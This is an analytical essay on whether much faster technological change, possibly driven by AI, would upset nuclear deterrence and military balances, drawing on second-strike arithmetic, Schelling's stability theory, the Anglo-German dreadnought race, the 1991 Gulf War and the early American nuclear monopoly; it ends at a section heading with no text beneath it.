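# Whether fast technological change short of a singularity would destabilise military balances and nuclear deterrence

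## Deterrence, stability and what the speed of change alters

Nuclear deterrence means persuading an adversary not to act because it would lose more than it gained. The United States and the Soviet Union relied on it through the Cold War, and the United States, Russia and China rely on it now. It requires each side to be able to absorb an attack and still hit back. New technology has repeatedly threatened that ability since 1945, and the threatened side has usually found a countermeasure in time. Specialists disagree about whether it still could if military technology advanced several times faster than usual. A state might find its forces exposed before it could protect them. Rivals might rush to build weapons, and in a crisis striking first might seem safer than waiting. Cheap countermeasures could limit these dangers, as could the years that armed forces take to adopt new technology.

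### What a second strike requires

Deterrence limits how much pressure one state can put on another. Sam Winter-Levy, who works on AI and national security at the Carnegie Endowment, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, illustrated this with the United States and Russia in an interview with the 80,000 Hours podcast. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, but an American president can push only so far on matters that Russian leaders regard as vital, such as their territory or the survival of their regime, before risking nuclear escalation.

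The ceiling holds only if the weaker side has a second-strike capability, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with devastating force. Counting warheads does not show whether it has one. In the 1950s the journalist Richard Rovere wrote that ten hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers would deter an enemy who had ten thousand missiles. Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, which did research for the US Air Force, replied in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958) that the ten bombers would probably never leave the ground. Even in ten separate shelters, each strong enough to withstand anything outside the rim of the bomb crater, a bomber would have about one chance in a million of surviving such an attack. Wohlstetter listed six hurdles for a retaliatory force. It has to run safely and affordably in peacetime, survive the attack, receive an order to retaliate,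 reach enemy territory, get through the defences there, and destroy its target despite shelters and evacuation.

States protect their nuclear weapons from attack by keeping them in silos, on trucks or in submarines. A silo is a reinforced shaft that shields a land-based missile from everything except a very close hit. The attacker knows where the silo is, so its safety depends on how accurate and reliable the attacker's missiles are. Russia and China also carry missiles on large trucks, which move between hiding places under netting, under bridges and in tunnels. American governments judged that voters would not tolerate missile trucks on their roads. Submarines hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean that radar cannot penetrate, and Britain relies on them alone.

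Bombers are easy targets on a runway. They can survive by taking off when a warning comes or by taking turns in the air, though the second method is expensive. Using congressional hearings from 1956, Wohlstetter found that American bombers averaged 31 flying hours in a 732-hour month, or about four per cent of the time. Many people in the 1950s believed that a third of the force was airborne at any moment.

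Lalwani described three ways to defeat a second strike. An attacker can destroy the weapons before launch in a disarming, or "splendid", first strike. It can cut the nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) network so that no order reaches the crews. Or it can intercept whatever the victim launches. Wohlstetter also listed civil defence, which the present discussion mostly omits. He thought that quite modest civil defence might keep the damage from ten bombs within tolerable limits.

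These methods are more effective in combination. If an attack on 300 weapons left 15, and missile defences stopped four out of five of those, three would get through. Winter-Levy pointed out that even a cyberattack that only delayed the order to retaliate could give the attacker more time to hunt for trucks and submarines.

### The arithmetic of survival

Suppose a state has *n* weapons and an attacker destroys each with probability *p*, independently of the others. On average, *n*(1 − *p*) weapons survive, and the chance that none survives is *pⁿ*. For 300 weapons and a probability of 0.95, about 15 survive on average, and the chance that none survives is about 2 in 10 million. To have a 90 per cent chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need a probability of about 0.9996 per weapon, or roughly one failure in 2,800 attempts.

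It is hard to see how an attacker could know that he had reached such a figure. To be 95 per cent confident from trials alone, he would need about 8,500 successes in a row, and no state can rehearse against its enemy's real submarines.

The weakest assumption in this calculation is that the attacker's success against one weapon is independent of its success against the others. Weapons of the same class share weaknesses, and sinking a submarine destroys all the missiles aboard. A new way of detecting submarines might expose every boat at sea, in which case the fleet's survival would depend mainly on whether the method works at all. The table keeps the attacker's chance of destroying any given weapon at 0.95 and varies only the size and grouping of the arsenal.

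| Arsenal | Average number surviving | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 300 weapons, each independent | 15 | 2 in 10 million |
| 20 weapons, each independent | 1 | 36% |
| 300 weapons on 15 submarines, 20 to a boat | 15 | 46% |
| 300 weapons that share a single weakness | 15 | 95% |

Small arsenals are vulnerable even when the risks to their weapons are independent. States with large arsenals can reduce the danger by basing their weapons in different ways. If silos, trucks and submarines each had a one-in-ten chance of becoming vulnerable through some breakthrough, and the breakthroughs were unrelated, the chance of all three becoming vulnerable would be one in a thousand. That figure is a little optimistic, because a single advance, such as reading the enemy's military communications, could help an attacker against both trucks and submarines.

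### How many surviving weapons are enough

Strategists have long disagreed about whether 15 surviving weapons would deter anyone. *Strategic Stability* (Colby and Gerson, 2013) traces the disagreement to two books from 1946. Bernard Brodie argued that atomic bombs chiefly threatened cities and that no victory was worth suffering retaliation. William Borden expected the two sides to attack each other's air bases, and thought a surprise attack on the enemy's atomic forces could decide the war. Strategists now use the term counterforce for such attacks, which target an adversary's weapons and command systems rather than its cities.

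Brodie's view is the usual one in universities today, according to the 80,000 Hours interview. Its supporters argue that if the United States destroyed 90 per cent of the Russian or Chinese arsenal, the remaining tenth could still devastate the United States. The relative size of the surviving forces therefore hardly matters, and pursuing an advantage is both pointless and dangerous. Borden's followers argue for damage limitation, which means destroying or intercepting enough enemy weapons to reduce retaliation, though not eliminate it. They say that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty, and that an adversary who believes the United States could limit its losses will take American threats more seriously. American governments have long followed Borden's view.

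Part of the reason was America's commitment to defend its allies. Gavin (2026), in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, points out that deterring an attack on American soil was never very hard compared with protecting West Germany against a larger Soviet army while keeping it from building a bomb. A president who accepted that any nuclear war would ruin his own country could not easily promise to start one to defend West Germany. That promise pushed American planners towards counterforce and striking early.

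The two schools disagree about how much technological improvements matter. If an attacker's chance of destroying each of 300 weapons rises from 0.80 to 0.95, the average number of survivors falls from 60 to 15, but the chance that none survives stays negligible. Brodie's school would say that nothing important had changed, while a damage limiter would say that the attacker's position had been transformed. Engineering can't settle the disagreement, because it depends on what losses a particular leader would find unbearable over a particular stake. Brodie's school seems to describe better what most leaders would risk. But a rival has to plan for what the other government might believe, and American policy gives Russian and Chinese planners good reason to worry well before a disarming strike is feasible.

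### Schelling's account of stability

The economist Thomas Schelling gave the worry its standard form in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), which asked whether two rational opponents could be driven to war as each came to fear the other's fear. *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (1960) applied the idea to false alarms. Schelling argued that wars result from decisions rather than accidents, but that an accident can push people into deciding on war when they believe that striking first brings an enormous advantage.

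Let *F* be what a leader expects to lose in a war he starts, *S* what he expects to lose in a war the enemy starts, and *q* his estimate of the chance that the enemy is about to strike. If he waits, his expected loss is *qS*, so striking first looks better once *q* exceeds *F/S*. When both sides' forces are exposed, whoever strikes first destroys much of what would have hit him. *F* might then be 40 on some scale and *S* 100, so striking first looks better once *q* exceeds 40 per cent. When both forces are secure, the two losses are nearly the same, say 95 and 100, and *q* would have to exceed 95 per cent. The enemy faces the same choice. If he knows that a modest suspicion could lead the other side to strike, he has more reason to expect an attack, and each side's estimate can push up the other's.

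Crisis stability is the condition in which neither side gains by striking first during a confrontation. Schelling thought the way to achieve it was to build forces that could survive a surprise attack. A state whose forces need warning to survive may have to launch on warning, which means firing in response to sensor reports before any warhead has landed. Its leader then has perhaps fifteen minutes to choose between firing, which risks starting a war by mistake, and waiting, which risks losing the means to retaliate. A state whose forces can ride out an attack can wait, and so can an enemy that knows this.

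Much American policy followed from this. In his foreword to the volume by Colby and Gerson, Schelling recalled that the United States kept bombers on airborne alert, retired missiles that took longer to fuel than a Soviet missile took to arrive, and moved to dispersed silos and submarines.

Arms-race stability, the condition in which neither side gains by building up its forces quickly, has a less obvious relation to the number of weapons. In *The strategy of conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) imagined a state that needs 100 missiles left after an attack, against an enemy whose missiles each have an even chance of destroying one of them. If the state starts with 200, the enemy must fire just over 200 to leave it with too few. If it starts with 400, the enemy needs more than 800, and if it starts with 800, more than 2,400. Larger forces on both sides could therefore be harder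 to disarm than small ones, so disarmament might not increase stability. The calculation again assumes that each shot is independent.

Gavin doubts that technical instability has caused many wars. Most historians no longer believe that mobilisation timetables dragged Europe into war in 1914, and Pearl Harbor followed American demands on Japan that both governments knew made war likely. The superpowers reached their understanding over Europe in 1963, when the United States was far ahead in nuclear weapons, and their relations soured after the 1972 arms treaties, which were supposed to bring stability. Schelling advised President Kennedy in 1961 to plan for using a few nuclear weapons over Berlin as a form of bargaining, which is hard to reconcile with his theory of stability.

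This is a good reason not to treat exposed forces as a sufficient cause of war. It is weaker evidence against Schelling's actual claim that fear of a first strike can turn an already dangerous quarrel into war, which James Acton restates in his chapter for Colby and Gerson. Acton also thinks a frightened state would be more likely to fire a few weapons to scare its opponent into backing down than to attempt a massive strike on the opponent's forces.

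### Rapid change and the two speeds

Rapid but non-singular change means technology advancing at several times its historical pace while states, factories and armed forces still limit what anyone can build and rivals can still respond. A singularity is a runaway acceleration, usually driven by self-improving AI, that outruns any rival's ability to respond. The boundary between them depends on whether rivals can respond, so no particular growth rate marks it.

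*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) compresses the century after 1925 into ten years. The Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, the bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later, and the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. The paper's forecast that AI able to do research could bring about such a decade is open to doubt, but the exercise is useful without it. The danger is that research would speed up while human deliberation and institutional schedules would not. If every process sped up tenfold, the same events would simply happen sooner. But a navy that still took fifteen years to design and build a submarine would launch it after technical progress that would previously have taken 150 years.

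In the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy reduces the question to how fast a technical lead turns into a usable military advantage compared with how fast the threatened state adapts. If the leader's forces can use a breakthrough *U* years after it happens, and the rival notices it after *N* years and needs *A* more to field an answer, the rival is vulnerable from year *U* to year *N + A*. This window lasts *N + A − U* years, and if that number is zero or less, there is no window.

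If the leader takes five years to adopt a breakthrough (*U*), and its rival takes one year to notice it (*N*) and four to answer it (*A*), the answer arrives just in time. If the leader hides the breakthrough for two more years, it gains a two-year window of advantage. If it instead cuts its adoption time from five years to two, the window lasts three years. Faster invention adds a further problem, since the next breakthrough may come before the answer to the last one is ready. A state that needs five years to respond can cope with a serious threat every twenty years, but probably not with one every four.

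American officials were already thinking in these terms in 1955, when a panel under James Killian, the president of MIT, reported to President Eisenhower on surprise attack. According to Colby and Gerson, the panel divided the coming years into periods, including one starting around 1956 or 1957 in which only the United States would have large numbers of multimegaton weapons. After that, if the United States strengthened its defences before the Soviet Union built such weapons, its power to deter would grow. If the Soviet weapons came first, that power would shrink dangerously, perhaps as early as 1958. From the mid-1960s the panel expected a stalemate in which surprise would no longer be decisive. It called this stalemate unstable and wanted to delay it for as long as possible, although later strategists came to regard it as the ideal.

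Visibility affects *N*. A rival can photograph sensors laid across an ocean or a national missile defence, but it can't see a state getting better at reading the satellite images and radio intercepts it already collects. Winter-Levy thinks AI could open larger windows this way. Secrecy has upset a strategic calculation before. In 1956 the physicist Patrick Blackett published a reassuring analysis of the nuclear balance, in which he thought it fairly safe to ignore the possibility of a decisive secret invention. He also dismissed as unlikely a report that the Americans could make a hydrogen bomb small enough for an intercontinental missile. The report was true, and Wohlstetter judged that it invalidated Blackett's figures.

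The rival has several advantages. The leader has to test the new capability, rewrite doctrine around it and persuade a president to risk the country on it, and better laboratories do not shorten any of these steps by much. The attacker also has to be nearly certain of success against every class of the rival's weapons at once. The defender only has to create doubt, often with decoys or netting that require no advanced technology. The cost-exchange ratio, which is what one side must spend to cancel each unit of the other side's spending, may therefore favour the less advanced state.

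Wohlstetter thought it a serious mistake for defenders to confuse their own uncertainty with the attacker's. An attacker chooses when to strike and may know far more than the defender about how well the attacking weapons work. Wohlstetter was writing about bombers at a few known bases, and his point applies less to trucks and submarines, which an attacker must first find. It still partly applies, because a defender who does not know what the attacker can see cannot tell whether his forces are still hidden.

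While a window is open, the leading state may consider preventive war, attacking now because it expects to be weaker later. The exposed state may adopt launch on warning or give field commanders authority to fire. These measures can restore its second-strike capability yet leave everyone less safe, because they make accidental war more likely. Trinkunas and Lin (2026), in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a journal roundtable on new technology and strategic stability, expect that such measures could reduce stability further. They also allow that rivals might use the same new technologies to restore the balance, though they do not yet see how.

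Four questions help to tell a dangerous advance from a manageable one. How long did it take to get from the first demonstration to forces that could use the advantage? Could the rival see it? How much money and how many years did the rival need to counter it? And what did the states involved do, since governments have sometimes held a large advantage without using it?

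## The battleship race after 1906 and the Gulf War of 1991

In 1906 Britain commissioned a battleship that outclassed every other afloat, and Germany had ships of the same kind within three years. In 1991 an American-led coalition attacked Iraq's army with guided bombs, stealth aircraft and night sights, none of which Iraq could have built in time. Both advances were in conventional weapons, so neither tested nuclear deterrence, but they show that the effect of new weapons on a military balance depends heavily on whether the weaker side can copy them.

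### HMS *Dreadnought*

A typical battleship of 1900 carried four heavy guns and a larger number of medium ones, and its engines drove it at about 18 knots. HMS *Dreadnought* had ten 12-inch guns, and its steam turbines, the first in any battleship, gave it 21 knots. Having heavy guns of a single size also made long-range fire more accurate, because gunners corrected their aim by watching where shells splashed and could not tell the splashes apart when guns of several sizes fired together. *Jane's Fighting Ships*, the standard annual reference on navies, rated the new ship equal to two or three ordinary battleships. Portsmouth dockyard laid it down in October 1905, and the navy commissioned it fourteen months later.

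The new ship erased much of Britain's lead, because Britain owned more of the old battleships than any other country. Ross (2004), in *Dreadnought*, writes that it "reset the whole process to zero" and that the British trusted themselves to build faster than the Germans. That overstates the loss a little, since for several years the German fleet also consisted of old ships. Britain also could not have prevented such ships from appearing for long. The US Congress had authorised two battleships with a similar armament in March 1905, and Japan began one planned on the same lines that May. If Britain had waited, its old fleet would probably have lost its value anyway, and Britain would have started the new race from behind.

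### Germany's answer

Secrecy gave Britain very little advantage, because the German naval attaché in London reported early in 1905, before work on the ship had started, that a new class of battleship was coming. Alfred von Tirpitz, the admiral who ran Germany's building programme, decided by the autumn to match it, and the German parliament approved the money in May 1906. The first German dreadnought, as people came to call such ships, entered service in October 1909. Britain therefore had dreadnoughts in service while Germany had none for a little under three years.

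Britain did not use it. For most of that time it had only one dreadnought and a few battlecruisers, which carried similar guns but traded armour for speed, and its older fleet was already much stronger than Germany's. John Fisher, the admiral who headed the navy, did suggest to King Edward VII that Britain sink the German fleet in harbour without warning, but the king thought the idea mad. German leaders worried about such an attack, and during a war scare in December 1904 the German ambassador to Britain had to reassure the Kaiser that none was coming.

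The two countries then competed to build dreadnoughts and large cruisers. The German law of 1906 provided for two dreadnoughts and a large cruiser each year. Late in 1907 the British Admiralty proposed slowing down to one of each, but in March 1908 Germany raised its rate to four large ships a year. After a public outcry, the British government ordered eight in a single year's programme. The table uses yearly figures for dreadnought battleships, excluding battlecruisers, from the History Learning Site, a teaching website. The figures appear to count launches.

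| Year | Britain | Germany | Running total, Britain to Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1906 | 1 | 0 | 1 to 0 |
| 1907 | 3 | 0 | 4 to 0 |
| 1908 | 2 | 4 | 6 to 4 |
| 1909 | 2 | 3 | 8 to 7 |
| 1910 | 3 | 1 | 11 to 8 |
| 1911 | 5 | 3 | 16 to 11 |
| 1912 | 3 | 2 | 19 to 13 |
| 1913 | 7 | 3 | 26 to 16 |
| 1914 | 3 | 1 | 29 to 17 |

By the end of 1909 Britain's lead over Germany in launched battleships had fallen to one, but the ships ordered after the outcry restored the lead. A launched hull needed a year or more of further work, so when war began in August 1914 fewer ships were ready than had been launched. By commissioning dates, Britain had about 20 dreadnoughts and nine battlecruisers in service, and Germany had about 14 and four. Wikipedia's *Tirpitz Plan* lists 17 German dreadnoughts and five battlecruisers by 1914, which must include ships still fitting out.

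Germany could copy the ship, but it could not afford to keep up with Britain. Its national debt doubled between 1900 and 1908, and it also had to widen the Kiel Canal so that dreadnoughts could pass between the Baltic and the North Sea, work that lasted until June 1914. Bernhard von Bülow, chancellor until 1909, came to doubt that Germany could pay for both Europe's largest army and its second-largest navy. According to 1914-1918-Online's *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (2015), Britain raised the money, even though doing so caused a constitutional crisis, and kept a clear superiority up to the war. From 1912 Germany largely gave up competing in battleships and put more effort into submarines.

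### Whether the race led to war

The case against the race is that it turned Britain into Germany's enemy. Tirpitz had expected a strong fleet to force Britain to make concessions, but by 1906 Fisher was calling Germany the "only probable enemy", and Britain moved closer to France and Russia. German leaders saw this as encirclement, which helped them get more money for ships.

But Britain had won the race at least two years before the war, and the crisis of 1914 began in the Balkans between states whose quarrels had little to do with battleships. World History Encyclopedia's *The Anglo-German Arms Race* counts the race as one of many causes of the war, but not the main one. 1914-1918-Online adds that the race both resulted from and shaped the hostility between Britain and Germany, so it is hard to say how hostile they would have been without it. The race probably explains Britain's choice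 of side better than it explains why the war began.

Armies may have mattered more than battleships. In a review of research on arms races, Nioutsikos, Travlos and Daskalopoulou cite the historian David Herrmann's argument that the competition in land forces made war more likely. German generals expected Russia's army reforms to put them at a serious disadvantage by about 1917, and some preferred to fight sooner.

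A smaller dreadnought race, between Greece and the Ottoman Empire, nearly led to a preventive war. After the Greek navy beat the Ottoman navy in the First Balkan War of 1912–13, the Ottoman government arranged to buy two dreadnoughts. Greece ordered its own, but they would arrive later. As Nioutsikos and colleagues recount, the Greek prime minister and a leading staff officer began to seriously consider attacking before the Ottoman ships could enter service. War in Europe broke out first, and Britain seized the Ottoman ships for its own fleet. Two or three ships were too few to decide a war between Britain and Germany, but both sides in the Aegean knew in advance when the new ships were due and that they could reverse the naval balance on delivery.

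### Counting arms races and wars

Individual cases can support either view, so political scientists have tried counting outcomes across many disputes. Wallace (1979), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, examined 99 serious disputes between major powers. He estimated how fast each side's military spending was growing beforehand and multiplied the two rates, so the result would be high only if both sides were arming quickly. Of the 28 disputes that followed such a race, 23 became wars, compared with three of the other 71.

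Hardly anyone now accepts such stark figures. Miller (2025), who retraces the debate in a statistics lesson, notes that Wallace never published his measure, that it could probably register a build-up by one side alone, and that the two world wars supplied most of his positive cases. Wallace counted each pair of enemies in a world war as a separate dispute, but one crisis in 1914 drew in most of those pairs together. The disputes were therefore not independent, and a similar problem arises with missiles on a single submarine.

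Diehl's *Arms Races and Escalation* (1983) changed the coding and recounted disputes between major powers from 1816 to 1970. A quarter of the disputes that followed a mutual build-up became wars, and almost 77 per cent of the wars had no such build-up before them. Those percentages fit three wars in 12 disputes with a build-up (25 per cent) and ten in 74 without one (about 14 per cent). Miller's version of the table, with three in 13 and nine in 73, seems to have two cells swapped. Chance alone would produce a gap as large as Diehl's about three times in ten. Diehl concluded that there was no apparent relationship, but with only 12 disputes that followed a build-up, he could easily have missed a real one.

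Sample (1997), in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, tried different measures of arms races on different lists of disputes and found a positive link between arms races and escalation to war whichever she used. The link held after the disputed pairs from the world wars were removed. In one of her counts, 14 of 53 disputes after an arms race became wars (26 per cent), against 17 of 204 without one (8 per cent). The corresponding figures in Miller's newer data on rival states are 20 of 95 (21 per cent) and 180 of 2,229 (8 per cent), though he warns that his measure of build-ups is unfinished. On these figures, a dispute is roughly three times as likely to become a war if it follows an arms race, but about three in four such disputes still end without war.

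All of these counts start from disputes, so they leave out any build-up that frightened a rival into avoiding a dispute altogether. *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles* (Gibler, Rider and Hutchison 2005) avoids this selection problem by identifying arms races among rival states from 1816 to 1993 without looking at whether a dispute followed. Arms races were still associated with more disputes and more wars, and there was no sign that they deterred. It is much harder to rule out that states arm because they already expect to fight, in which case the arms race is mostly a symptom of that expectation.

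Nioutsikos and colleagues report that the link Sample found between arms races and war among major powers holds only before 1945. Nuclear weapons may be the reason, though major powers have fought each other so rarely since then that there are few wars to explain. *Military Spending and War* (Benmelech and Monteiro, 2025), a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, covers 161 countries over the 75 years after 1948. It finds no rise in conflict in the years just after a spending increase. Ten years later, a 12 per cent increase in spending is associated with a 2 per cent lower likelihood of conflict. However, most of the conflicts in the study are civil wars, and it finds no significant effect either way on direct fighting between two states.

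All of this research measures military spending rather than the speed of technological change, and a state can spend more on the same weapons or spend the same on much better ones. In 1958 the political scientist Samuel Huntington distinguished races in numbers from races in quality, and thought the races in numbers more likely to end in war. *Dreadnought* illustrates why races in quality might be safer, since a new type of weapon gives the side that is behind a fresh start. Lewis Fry Richardson, who pioneered the mathematics of arms races, suspected that the dangerous ones were those that kept accelerating, but later researchers have mostly not tested that. The statistics are therefore decent evidence that disputes before 1945 were more dangerous during arms build-ups, but weak evidence about what several decades of invention in a few years would do.

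### Iraq's defeat in 1991

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and a coalition led by the United States drove it out early the next year. Situational Awareness, an essay series by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, uses the war as an analogy for a lead in AI. It presents the war as proof of how much a lead of twenty or thirty years in military technology matters. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and months to dig in, and the coalition barely matched it in troops, tanks and artillery. The ground war took 100 hours. Aschenbrenner puts the coalition's losses at 292 dead and 31 tanks, and Iraq's at 20,000 to 50,000 dead and more than 3,000 tanks.

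The 100-hour ground war followed more than five weeks of bombing, and accidents caused about half of the coalition deaths. Estimates of Iraqi deaths vary widely. American analysts concluded after the war that Iraq had far fewer men in and around Kuwait than the roughly half a million they had assumed, partly because so many had deserted. Even so, armies have rarely won so large a battle with so few losses.

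Technology contributed in several ways. F-117 stealth aircraft, whose shape and coating made them hard to detect on radar, bombed Baghdad from the first night, and Iraq never shot one down. Laser-guided bombs could hit a single bunker or bridge. At night, aircrews used infrared sensors to find tanks, which stayed warmer than the surrounding sand, and destroyed them one at a time. They had much less success against Iraq's mobile missiles. American tank crews had thermal sights that worked in darkness and blowing dust, so they could often hit Iraqi tanks whose crews had not yet seen them.

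Iraq could not respond to American weapons by building its own versions, as Germany had done after *Dreadnought*. It imported its best weapons, an embargo had cut it off from suppliers, and it had about five months between its invasion of Kuwait and the first bombs. Secrecy was not the main obstacle, since American aircraft had used laser-guided bombs in Vietnam and the Pentagon had acknowledged the F-117 in 1988.

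### Biddle's argument about skill

Stephen Biddle, an American political scientist, argued in *Victory Misunderstood* (1996) that the weapons mattered but could not alone account for such low losses. US Marines in an older type of tank, and soldiers in lightly armoured vehicles that Iraqi tank guns could easily have pierced, also suffered very few casualties. Some units of Iraq's Republican Guard survived the bombing and fought back, to almost no effect, so losses were not low simply because the bombing had left no one to fight.

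Biddle studied one such fight in detail. On 26 February 1991, at a map line called 73 Easting, American cavalry ran into a Republican Guard force during a sandstorm and destroyed it with hardly any loss. The Iraqis had made basic mistakes. Many of their tanks stood at ground level behind heaps of sand, which showed the attackers where to aim and did not stop American shells. Tanks dug into pits would have been much harder to see and hit. The Iraqis had also posted no scouts far enough forward to give warning, and their gunnery was poor. In computer simulations of the battle, American losses rose sharply if the Iraqis avoided these mistakes, and also rose if the Americans lost their technological advantages. Biddle concluded that technology had magnified the effect of a gap in skill. Better sights and guns made a defender's errors far more damaging than before, but would have helped the Americans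 much less against a defender who made fewer of them.

Simulations depend on their assumptions, and the effects of equipment and training are hard to separate in the war itself, because the side with the better equipment was also better trained. Long bombing and hunger would have weakened good troops too. But even without knowing the exact size of Biddle's effect, I see a problem for Aschenbrenner's reading.

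The Gulf War shows only what a technological lead of a few decades does against a badly trained army, and Russia and China may not make Iraq's mistakes.

Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, extends the point to fights between advanced armies. These armies have learned from heavy firepower to spread out, hide and give up ground rather than hold a fixed line, so even a very clever attacker finds it difficult to break through. In Ukraine both sides have answered drones with jamming and plain netting. Any system that gives one side a large advantage becomes the other side's main target, so the advantage lasts only as long as factories can replace what the enemy destroys. Weisiger accepts that armies unprepared for modern battle should not fight an elite opponent, but he expects the gains against a competent army to be real but smaller.

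### From invention to useful forces

The winners in 1991 had also been slow to adopt guided weapons. American aircraft first dropped laser-guided bombs in combat in 1968, and guided weapons still made up less than a tenth of what the coalition dropped on Iraq 23 years later. To use such bombs widely, an air force has to buy them in quantity, fit aircraft with aiming equipment, train crews and find targets precise enough to be worth the expense.

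Michael Horowitz, another American political scientist, offered a general account of such delays in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010). He argued that the spread of a military innovation depends on how much it costs and how much an armed force must reorganise to use it. High costs limit adoption to rich states. The need to reorganise can hold back even rich states, because it threatens established careers and habits, and it can favour a newer power with less to unlearn. Horowitz also distinguished between when a technology first appears and when somebody demonstrates its full use in war.

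Aircraft carriers show how long that can take. Britain had a carrier with a full-length flight deck in 1918, but it was the Japanese and American navies that learned to use carriers in large groups. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor with such a group in 1941, 23 years later. China commissioned its first carrier only in 2012. Rivals had long known what a carrier looked like but lacked the trained pilots, deck crews, escorts and years of practice that make one useful.

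Horowitz's two requirements help explain why Germany caught up with *Dreadnought* so quickly. The ship was very expensive, but a navy that already ran battleships could use it without a new kind of officer or battle plan. The methods of 1991 required much more change. China's military leaders watched the Gulf War closely and rewrote their strategy in 1993 around high-technology war, but building forces to match took decades.

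Militaries are likely to be quickest to adopt advances that fit their existing equipment and routines. Better software for reading satellite images, for example, might need no new satellites and few new crews.

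## The American nuclear monopoly and its end, 1945 to 1962

For four years after the Second World War only the United States had atomic bombs, and for several years more it could have done far greater damage to the Soviet Union than it would have suffered in return. American leaders expected to lose this advantage, much as the Greek government in 1914 expected to lose its naval lead once the Ottoman dreadnoughts arrived. Some Americans wanted to attack before the advantage was gone. Presidents Truman and Eisenhower both decided against it. By 1962 each country had missiles that could reach the other, though the Soviet Union had few.

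### How fast the balance changed

The United States tested its first bomb in July 1945 and dropped two more on Japan in August. Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin set up a special committee to build a Soviet bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked on the American project, passed its designs to Soviet intelligence. On 29 August 1949 Soviet scientists exploded a close copy of the Nagasaki bomb.

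The Soviet government kept the test secret. Five days later an American weather aircraft flying between Japan and Alaska collected radioactive dust from it, and Truman announced the test on 23 September. American intelligence had thought the first Soviet bomb would most likely come in 1953.

The table uses warhead estimates from CNDP's *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*, a list from an Indian disarmament coalition.

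| Year | United States | Soviet Union | American warheads per Soviet warhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 6 | 0 | – |
| 1949 | 235 | 1 | 235 |
| 1950 | 369 | 5 | 74 |
| 1955 | 3,057 | 200 | 15 |
| 1960 | 20,434 | 1,605 | 13 |
| 1962 | 27,387 | 3,322 | 8 |

The early American figures are probably too high, since the US government's declassified count is 170 for 1949 and 299 for 1950. Using the bombs also required aircraft and crews. In mid-1948 only about 30 American bombers could carry an atomic weapon, and a team of 39 men needed more than two days to assemble one. By June 1950 more than 260 aircraft could deliver bombs to Soviet targets, while the Soviet Union could reach the United States only by sending bombers on one-way flights or hiding bombs aboard merchant ships. The United States therefore spent most of its monopoly building a force that could exploit it, and its best opportunity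 to attack came after the monopoly ended.

The gap between the two countries was shorter for the next two advances, the hydrogen bomb and the intercontinental missile. Hydrogen bombs draw much of their energy from nuclear fusion and can be hundreds of times more powerful than the bombs of 1945. The United States exploded its first in November 1952, using a device the size of a building, and the Soviet Union tested a comparable design three years later. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental missile, which could cross from one country to the other in about half an hour. The American equivalent entered service in 1959. In November 1960 the submarine USS *George Washington* began its first patrol, carrying 16 nuclear missiles that it could launch from under water.

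American officials also misjudged the missile race, this time by overestimating Soviet progress. After the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in October 1957, many of them expected it to have hundreds of intercontinental missiles within a few years. In September 1961, drawing on satellite photographs, American intelligence estimated that it had between 10 and 25.

### The argument for preventive war

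Leslie Groves, the general who had run the wartime bomb project, argued early in 1946 that if the United States were truly realistic, it would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons. The philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy. John von Neumann, a mathematician who had helped design the Nagasaki bomb, favoured an early attack.

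Preventive war had the most support in the Air Force, but the Secretary of the Navy, Francis Matthews, also said publicly in August 1950 that the United States should be willing to start a war to compel peace. Days later the head of the Air War College, Orvil Anderson, told a newspaper that he could destroy the Soviet Union's atomic sites within a week if ordered to. The Air Force suspended Anderson, and Truman told the country that preventive war was a weapon of dictators.

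Officials had already examined the question in secret. In early 1950 a team under Paul Nitze, the State Department's head of policy planning, reviewed American strategy after the Soviet test. Its report, the National Security Council's *NSC 68*, warned that within four or five years the Soviet Union would be able to make a devastating surprise atomic attack. Nitze's team expected the Soviets to have 200 bombs by mid-1954. CNDP's list has an estimate of 150 for that year, so this forecast was much more accurate than the one for the first Soviet test.

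NSC 68, a 1950 National Security Council report, considered four courses: continuing existing policies, isolation, war, and a rapid build-up of Western strength. It recommended the build-up. It advised against war because many Americans would probably find a surprise attack repugnant, and because atomic bombing alone was unlikely to make the Soviet government surrender or stop the Soviet army from overrunning most of Europe and Asia. Congress might not have paid for the build-up if North Korea had not invaded South Korea that June. According to Teaching American History's *NSC 68*, the amount requested for the armed services rose from under $13 billion in the spring of 1950 to over $60 billion in 1951.

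After taking office in 1953, Eisenhower considered preventive war more than once. That September he wrote to his Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, that an endless arms race might drive the country to war or dictatorship. If so, Americans would have to ask whether duty to future generations required them to start the war at the best available moment. In 1954 a study group working for the Joint Chiefs of Staff proposed that the government consider deliberately provoking war before Soviet hydrogen bombs became a serious threat. Eisenhower rejected the idea, and his basic policy paper of late 1954 ruled out both preventive war and acts intended to provoke one. By then his administration had adopted massive retaliation, the threat to answer aggression with large-scale nuclear attack, and its planners expected an eventual stalemate in which both sides would be reluctant to start a general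 war.

In *A "Wasting Asset"* (winter 1988–89), the historian Marc Trachtenberg showed that senior officials had taken preventive war far more seriously than earlier histories suggested. He also argued that the shifting balance had affected everyday policy. In the winter of 1950–51, American leaders thought their forces were too weak for a general war, so they avoided widening the Korean War. By 1953, rearmament had given them far more bombs and aircraft, and they were more willing to escalate.

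His evidence that officials worried about the balance is strong. It is harder to show that the balance caused the change in Korea, because Eisenhower had also replaced Truman, Stalin had died in March 1953, and two years of stalemate had made Americans impatient to end the war.

### Why the United States held back

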